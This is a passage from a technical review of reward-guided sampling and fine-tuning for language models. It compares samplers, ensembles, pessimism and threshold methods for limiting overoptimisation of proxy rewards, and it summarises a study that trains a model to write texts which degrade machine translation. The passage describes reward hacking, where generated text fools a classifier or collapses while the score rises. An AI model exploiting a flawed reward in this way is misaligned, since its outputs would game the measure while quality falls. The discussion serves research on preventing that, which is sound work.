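- COLD moves through the whole space, including points that are not words. Its long-run distribution over that space can be very different from the intended distribution over texts.
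- MuCoLa takes a noisy step along the gradient and then jumps to the nearest word. The gradient at each word does not determine the difference in energy between words, so different targets can produce the same moves.
- SVS divides the space into cells, one around each word, and assumes that the cells have equal volume under a bell-curve distribution. This is unrealistic for real language models.

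Du and colleagues instead used the gradient only to suggest revisions. Their p-NCG sampler proposes a new text x′ with probability

q(x′ | x) ∝ exp(−½ ∇U(x)·(x′ − x) − ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ / 2α).

The first term favours words that the gradient predicts will lower the energy. The second discourages large jumps, for which this prediction is unreliable, and α sets the step size. The program then calculates the true energy of the proposal and accepts it with probability

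min{1, exp(U(x) − U(x′)) q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)}.

An inaccurate gradient slows the chain but does not change the distribution it converges to. A companion sampler, GwL, revises one word at a time, which works better once the text has begun to stabilize.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on restaurant reviews and steered it towards seven types of food. They generated 140 twenty-token texts with each method. A separate classifier judged whether each text was about the intended type of food.

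| Method | On target (%) | Perplexity | Distinct words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 12 | 5.10 | 40 |
| SVS | 92 | 13.9 | 22 |
| p-NCG | 96 | 6.82 | 23 |
| p-NCG, then GwL | 99 | 5.17 | 20 |

SVS lost a great deal of fluency when controlling the text, but the corrected samplers achieved more control with almost no increase in perplexity. Most of the loss under SVS therefore came from the sampler. This evidence is limited because perplexity was measured with the same language model that was part of the target, the share of distinct words halved, and nobody rated the texts.

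In Singhal and colleagues' toxicity experiment, gradient guidance made SSD-LM's text less fluent. The guidance also lacked a correction step, so it is unclear how much of the loss in fluency came from the toxicity reward.

Later methods apply the same principle to diffusion models. Wang and colleagues train a function that steers each denoising step towards text likely to earn a high reward, then use weights to correct for the steering. They retrain the function in small stages because learning directly from a distant target is unstable. They report higher rewards than other samplers given the same computation, but somewhat less diverse text.

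### When the rewarded score itself falls

In a separate experiment, Dang and colleagues ran particle Gibbs on 128-token MDLM texts with 128 denoising steps. The table gives the percentage of texts with the desired attribute after one iteration.

| Particles | Acceptability | Toxicity | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 97.7 |
| 32 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 99.0 |
| 64 | 85.7 | 96.3 | 99.7 |
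| 128 | 86.3 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| 256 | 78.7 | 98.7 | 99.3 |

Acceptability falls by 8.6 points from 16 to 256 particles, while toxicity rises and sentiment stays near 100%. The fall in acceptability is worse than the diminishing returns that Dang and colleagues describe as the general pattern. They give no error bars, but if each figure comes from 300 texts, as in their main experiment, the difference has a standard error of about 3 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. Runs that divided 256 particles among two, four or eight iterations also did badly, scoring 80.0, 73.0 and 77.0.

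The proxy reward's own pass rate fell, so this is not reward hacking. The tilted distribution probably doesn't explain the decline either. More particles should bring the output closer to p*, where nearly every text should pass if λ is around 10. The toxicity results suggest the tilt was strong, since only 0.3% of unsteered texts were toxic in Singhal and colleagues' experiments.

The cause is unknown, but provisional acceptability scores may be especially misleading. A single insult can make a text toxic, and it stays in place once the model has written it. Acceptability depends on how all the words fit together, and Lee and colleagues found that revisions near the end of generation improved it most. Early acceptability scores may therefore be mostly noise, and using 256 particles gives the sampler more chances to select one because of a scoring error. This cannot fully explain the decline,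 because such errors should cancel with enough particles, and the decline would eventually have to reverse.

Another possibility is that the program has a fault, such as incorrect weights or a difference between the text the sampler scores and the text the experimenters evaluate. Incorrect weights have a precedent in a sampler that Yadala Chanchu and colleagues tested. In one configuration, its toxicity rate fell from 13% to 3% when the number of particles rose from four to eight.

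One could test the first conjecture by comparing each reward's provisional and final scores. To check whether the published evaluation used the same text that the sampler scored, one could record the final score inside the sampler and compare it with the published score.

### What an exact sampler would return

For acceptability, one can check the tilted distribution p* without particle steering by drawing 1,000 ordinary MDLM texts, weighting each by exp(10 r(x)), and picking texts at random in proportion to these weights. If about 29% pass and the scores are as assumed earlier, the effective sample size is about 290, which is enough to approximate p* well. If readers dislike these texts too, the fault lies with the reward or with λ. The check fails for rare attributes. If 0.3% of texts are toxic, a sample of 1,000 contains about three toxic texts, and the effective sample size is about 3.

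A better sampler makes fewer errors of its own, but its output also reflects the reward's errors more closely. Du and colleagues caution that samplers that converge to the correct distribution don't necessarily produce better text, because earlier methods may have had biases that happened to help. In the example with four kinds of text, suppose an engineer sets λ = 50, but the sampler is so weak that its output matches the tilted distribution at λ = 3. Switching to an exact sampler raises the mean score from 0.83 to 0.98 but lowers mean quality from 0.64 to 0.37.

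## What keeps the text good while the score is raised?

A sampler that follows the score accurately lowers text quality when the score ranks worse texts above better ones. Engineers can change the score or, with less effort, weaken its influence on selection.

### Stopping at the peak

In the worked example with four invented kinds of text, mean quality peaked at 0.64 for the exponential tilt and at 0.61 for best-of-n (with n = 2). Lowering n or λ can bring the sampler back to that peak but can't raise it, and someone still has to find where the peak is.

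Khalaf and colleagues propose a sampler with finer control than best-of-n and a procedure for choosing the setting. The sampler, Best-of-Poisson, uses a random number of drafts. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many texts and returns the highest-scoring one. Because μ can take any positive value, the pressure can increase smoothly, whereas n has to jump from one draft to two. Averaging best-of-n's density over the random number of drafts gives the density of the winner's score rank u:

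q_μ(u) = (μu + 1) exp(μ(u − 1)).

Apart from the factor μu + 1, the Best-of-Poisson density is an exponential tilt in the rank. At the same mean rank, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the exact tilt, so it is a practical substitute for the exact tilt, which nobody can sample directly. But it approximates a tilt by rank, not by score. In the worked example, its best mean quality is only 0.60, because ranking exaggerates the small difference between a good text that scores 0.90 and a bland one that scores 0.99.

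The tuning procedure, HedgeTune, works for best-of-n, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson:

1. Generate texts from the base model and record a proxy reward and a true-quality score for each.
2. Replace the proxy rewards with ranks between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate how fast mean quality changes as the setting increases. For best-of-n, this slope is the average of Q(u) × (1/n + log u) over the winners' ranks, where Q(u) is the quality at rank u.
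4. Search numerically for the setting at which the slope is zero. For best-of-n, round it to a whole number.

The search relies on the theorem that quality has at most one turning point, but the worked example has two. The slope is zero near n = 2.1, which correctly rounds to 2, and again near n = 25, where quality is lowest. A program that accepts the first point it finds with zero slope could return either. Estimating quality at every n and choosing the best n avoids this.

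HedgeTune needs true-quality scores once, for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use, but then the judge's errors affect the chosen setting. If people provide the scores, it makes sense for them to rate mostly high-ranking drafts, since a strong sampler returns those.

One test used 60,000 generated responses to a single prompt. The true reward was defined to equal the proxy except among the top-scoring 5%, where it fell as the proxy rose. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. Ordinary best-of-n was not tuned, so much of the gain might also come from using it with a smaller n. In tests with trained proxies, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ kept the gold reward at its peak as n grew.

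### Distrusting rare text

A proxy reward is often least reliable on texts that the base model seldom writes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much this limits any sampler. Their answer depends on two quantities. One is ε, the root-mean-square difference between the reward and true quality over the base model's ordinary output. The other is *coverage*, which measures how often the base model writes the kind of text one wants. If q is the distribution one would like to match, then

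C = E_q[q(x)/p(x)].

If q consists of the best 1% of the base model's texts, C is 100. C is large when coverage is poor. Huang and colleagues prove that for any sampler, however much computation it uses, there are cases where its mean quality is at least ¼√C × ε below q's.

Their bound for best-of-n has two parts. The first shrinks roughly as C/n, because more drafts make it more likely that one is good. The second is √n × ε, where ε is the reward's root-mean-square error. It grows with n because best-of-n can make a text up to n times as probable, which can multiply the mean squared error by n. Even at the best n, the bound shrinks only as ε^(2/3), so reducing the reward's error to an eighth would reduce the bound only to about a quarter.

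Huang and colleagues' alternative, inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty in the objective J with a penalty based on the χ² divergence, D = ½ E_p[(q(x)/p(x) − 1)²]. The best distribution is then

q(x) = p(x) × max{0, λ(r(x) − c)},

where the cutoff c makes the probabilities add up to one. Texts that score below c never appear, and above c the weight rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. For a score between 0 and 1 and λ = 10, no text can become more than 11 times as probable as before. The exponential tilt allows a factor of up to about 22,000.

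This counts as pessimism because the average size of the reward's error under q is at most √(1 + 2D) × ε, so the penalty increases with the largest average error the sampler could be exploiting. The program estimates c from a batch of drafts, then checks drafts one by one, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. This takes on the order of λ drafts, compared with e^λ for the same procedure with the exponential tilt.

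With the right λ, the shortfall is at most a constant times √C × ε, and no sampler can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. For a fixed λ, extra drafts cannot push quality below the guaranteed level. The right λ depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown, so choosing it in practice requires some data on true quality.

In the worked example, this method reaches a mean quality of 0.68, higher than the exponential tilt's 0.64. But at λ = 50 its mean quality is only 0.46, because the guarantee holds as n grows, not as λ grows. The guarantee is also weak when the reward measures the wrong thing. In the same example, ε is 0.31, and C is 3.3 for a sampler that returns only good texts. Even if the constant were 1, the guarantee would allow a mean quality as low as 0.34, well below the unsteered model's 0.59.

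Huang and colleagues tested the method with a small chat model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. The table shows the gain in accuracy over the base model on GSM8K, in per cent, with up to 8,192 drafts per question.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-based, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-based, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 |

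Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Across three sets of problems, it had a higher average than best-of-n in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues also report results for pessimism at its best λ while keeping n fixed for best-of-n, which favours their method.

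### Caution

*From Curiosity to Caution* criticises this approach as too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike. Its own method lowers a response's score more the less familiar the response is to the reward model. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical responses from the base model. The predictor's error should be larger on unfamiliar responses. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward, then runs ordinary best-of-n on the adjusted reward.

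The researchers trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the best result at any n before the slash and the result at n = 512 after it.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| reward and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

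On GSM8K, caution adds 3.3 percentage points of accuracy at the peak and 9.6 at n = 512. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares caution's peak with the ordinary method's result at n = 512. Even with caution, accuracy falls slightly after the peak.

How well the penalty works depends on what the predictor learns to reproduce. When the target was a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy at n = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution at the same weight. The larger predictors had about half the error of the small ones but selected slightly worse responses, apparently because they also reproduced activations for unfamiliar responses.

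On the two harder sets of problems, the penalty worked better without the reward, and choosing the most typical response was more reliable than choosing the highest-scoring one. Format probably explains part of this. In the printed examples, caution moved the wrong laundry answer, which lacks the required marker, from first to 996th among 1,000 responses, and the short, correct answer about rodents from 976th to first.

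Typicality would be a poor guide for a model like MDLM. About 71% of its unsteered texts fail the acceptability test, so a predictor trained on its output would rate garbled text as typical. Training the predictor on human text should work better, but blandness would remain a problem because bland sentences are common in human text too.

### Several classifiers for one attribute

If different classifiers make different mistakes, a text that fools one of them may not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five preference reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways:

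- the mean;
- the minimum, so that a single sceptical member can keep a text's score low;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement.

The experiments used best-of-n with up to 12,500 drafts and a larger reward model as the gold standard. With accurate training labels, all three ways of combining the scores (the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty) improved the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the improvement was about 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation with either set of labels, but the mean did with the noisy labels. One model that scores a draft far too high can raise the mean even if the other four are right.

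Suppose four acceptability classifiers give a text 0.95 and a fifth gives it 0.30. The mean is 0.82 and the minimum is 0.30. Subtracting 0.5 times the variance, the multiplier that worked best for Coste and colleagues, lowers the mean only to 0.79. Scores between 0 and 1 have a small variance, so an acceptability ensemble would need a larger multiplier.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that ensembles of models with separate pre-training beat those whose models differ only in fine-tuning. Two reward models built on different pre-trained networks gave the highest score to different drafts, out of the same 16, more than half the time. But taking the minimum score across the ensemble did worse than taking the mean or median. They also note that preference comparisons determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt,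 so each model may add its own constant to those scores. Unless training removes these constants, the minimum is meaningless. Classifiers trained on yes-or-no labels avoid this problem.

Pre-training each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (*Scalable Ensembling*, 2024) instead puts several scoring layers on one shared network and takes the minimum of their outputs. This saves compute, but the members differ only in their last layer, so they probably share more of their errors. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier work found that such members resisted reward hacking less well than members that each had their own small adjustments to the network's weights.

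Even separately pre-trained members of an ensemble make the same errors when they learn the same misleading pattern from the same labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that fine-tuning against such ensembles still produced summaries that were too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy. An ensemble of CoLA classifiers likewise cannot detect faults that the labels don't cover.

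### Adding and multiplying rewards

An engineer who wants more than grammar can combine acceptability with scores for other qualities. Likelihood is easy to add because the language model computes it anyway, but the tilted distribution already includes the base model's probability, p(x). If the reward is c(x) + 0.1 log p(x), then at λ = 10 the target becomes proportional to p(x)² exp(10 c(x)). Squaring p(x) favours the base model's most predictable texts, which are often repetitive.

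Multiplying scores instead of averaging them makes it harder for a high score to compensate for a very low one. A draft with an acceptability score of 0.95 and a relevance score of 0.10 has almost the same average as one with 0.60 and 0.50, but the second draft's product is about three times as high (0.30 against 0.10). Multiplying still allows trade-offs, since an 11% rise in one score cancels a 10% fall in the other.

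A recent fine-tuning study uses a weighted sum that includes an acceptability score. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a Llama model to rewrite English texts so that translation programs would handle them badly. The reward adds five terms:

| Term | Weight | Value before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| translation difficulty | 1.0 | 5 × the fall in predicted translation quality, limited to between −2 and 2 |
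| meaning | 0.8 | 0.5 if similarity to the original is at least 0.70, otherwise −0.5 |
| acceptability | 0.5 | 2c − 1, where c is the acceptability score |
| length | 0.4 | highest near the original length; −2 below half or above twice that length |
| error count | 0.2 | falls as a grammar checker finds more errors |

The acceptability term uses TextAttack's RoBERTa classifier. If c fell from 1 to 0, the total would fall by 1.0, which a fall of 0.2 in predicted translation quality would fully offset.

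After 2,000 training steps, the rewrites were still readable. Human raters scored translations of the rewrites at 41 out of 100, compared with 57 for translations of the originals. Grammaticality fell only from 70 to 67, and naturalness from 67 to 60. Naturalness scores from a language-model judge had instead risen, from 82 to 87. With further training, the predicted translation quality mostly kept falling, as intended, but the text collapsed. By step 3,000, a sentence about Guinness losing its cool had become "High-five" repeated over and over.

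The published scores show how failing the similarity test could still raise the total reward. The repeated "High-five" gets 1.15 more from the difficulty term than the readable rewrite from step 2,000. That is more than the 0.8 it would lose by failing the test, but not enough to offset a large fall in acceptability as well. Zogaj and colleagues dealt with the collapse by choosing an earlier version of the model, using measures that were not in the reward, such as counts of repeated word pairs, to help them choose.

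### Grammatical enough

An earlier version of their reward kept increasing as a rewrite's similarity to the original approached 1. This rewarded the model for changing almost nothing, and the model collapsed sooner. The threshold of 0.70 removed the incentive to copy. An acceptability reward has the same weakness if it is higher for a score of 0.99 than for 0.90 when a reader would see no difference.

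With a threshold, the sampler draws texts from the base model until one has an acceptability score of at least t, and returns that text. The target distribution is the base model's distribution restricted to texts that pass. In the worked example with t = 0.8, good texts make up 67% of the output, bland ones 22% and classifier-fooling ones 11%. Mean quality is 0.70, higher than the exponential tilt achieves at any λ, because the threshold removes ungrammatical text without favouring bland text over good.

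Accepting any text that passes also limits how far the output distribution moves from the base model's. If a fraction s of the base model's texts pass, the KL divergence is log(1/s), however many drafts the program may draw. For MDLM, 28.9% pass, which gives 1.24 nats and an average of 3.5 drafts per returned text. However, texts that fool the classifier are accepted like any other passing text, and in the example their share rises from 5% to more than 10%.

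A program can also set separate minimum scores for grammar, relevance and variety, so that better grammar cannot compensate for irrelevance. Each extra minimum makes passing drafts rarer. If the program then picks the most relevant of the passing drafts, it is optimizing the relevance score, which needs its own safeguards.

A strict pass-or-fail reward gives particle steering little guidance, because most unfinished texts fail. A capped score such as min(c, 0.9) rewards improvement only up to 0.9. In the worked example, mean quality under this reward rises towards 0.70 as λ grows and stays there. But the cap worsens the difference potential's known weakness with bounded scores, because more particles reach the maximum early.

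Some requirements can be checked without a learned score. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) steers Llama 3.1 8B with short programs that check for particular constructions, such as those a language learner might be practising. A larger language model writes a program for each of 1,222 grammar skills. With 16 particles and programs written by GPT-4o-mini, Llama did about as well as GPT-4o-mini on its own. Programs written by the stronger GPT-5.4 improved Llama's results, but not to the level of GPT-5.4 itself. The checks rely on a parser that makes mistakes, but an engineer can read a faulty check and correct it, which is much harder with a classifier's weights.

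### Retraining on the sampler's failures

The sampler's outputs are good training data for a better classifier, because they include texts that the current one overrates. An engineer can collect the highest-scoring outputs, ask readers to label them, add them to the training set and retrain. The set should include high-scoring texts that readers liked. Otherwise, the classifier may learn to penalize a harmless feature that the failures share, such as short sentences.

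In the worked example, suppose retraining lowers the score of the classifier-fooling texts from 0.97 to 0.30. The best mean quality rises from 0.64 to 0.71, near λ = 5. At λ = 50, however, 97% of the output is now bland and mean quality is 0.42. A second round of retraining could lower the score of bland texts to 0.40. Good texts would then score highest, and quality would rise with λ towards 0.90. But the bland texts were grammatical, so the classifier would no longer measure acceptability and would instead be a small quality model trained on whatever the readers happened to dislike.

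Each round of retraining can expose a rarer failure, because real output contains more than four kinds of text. Suppose a fifth kind has a base probability of 0.001, a score of 0.98 and a quality of 0.1. At λ = 50 with the original classifier, it would make up only 0.5% of the output, and readers might never see it. After the two rounds of retraining have removed its competitors, it would make up 15%.

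*From Curiosity to Caution* says that listing every way to exploit a reward is intractable, although good examples are fairly easy to collect. Retraining can still be worthwhile, since each round may raise the peak or move it to a stronger setting. The peak needs remeasuring after every round, because the old λ was chosen for the old classifier. None of the acceptability experiments by Singhal, Dang or Lee and their colleagues retrained the classifier, so there are no measurements of how quickly the gains would shrink.

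### Does a strong base model make this unnecessary?

Language models that are already fluent have little need for a grammaticality reward, because they rarely write ungrammatical sentences. Zogaj and colleagues' results support this. Before fine-tuning, their 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote texts with an average of 1.06 detected errors each, down from 3.45 in the originals. Human raters scored its grammar 75 out of 100 and that of the originals 70. This reasoning does not apply to a model like MDLM.

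The reward may still do harm when most of a model's drafts are already grammatical. Suppose 98% are, so that even perfect selection could improve that figure by only two points. If the acceptability scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, a tilt at λ = 10 raises the mean score by only about 0.004 and hardly changes the text. Best-of-64 depends only on how the drafts rank, so it still moves about 3.17 nats from the base model.

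If the ranking of these grammatical drafts is mostly noise, the extra 63 drafts waste computation. If it favours short, bland sentences, quality can fall from n = 2 onwards, because removing garbled text brings no initial gain. A threshold avoids most of both problems. With 98% of drafts passing, the program nearly always returns the first one, and the KL divergence is 0.02 nats.
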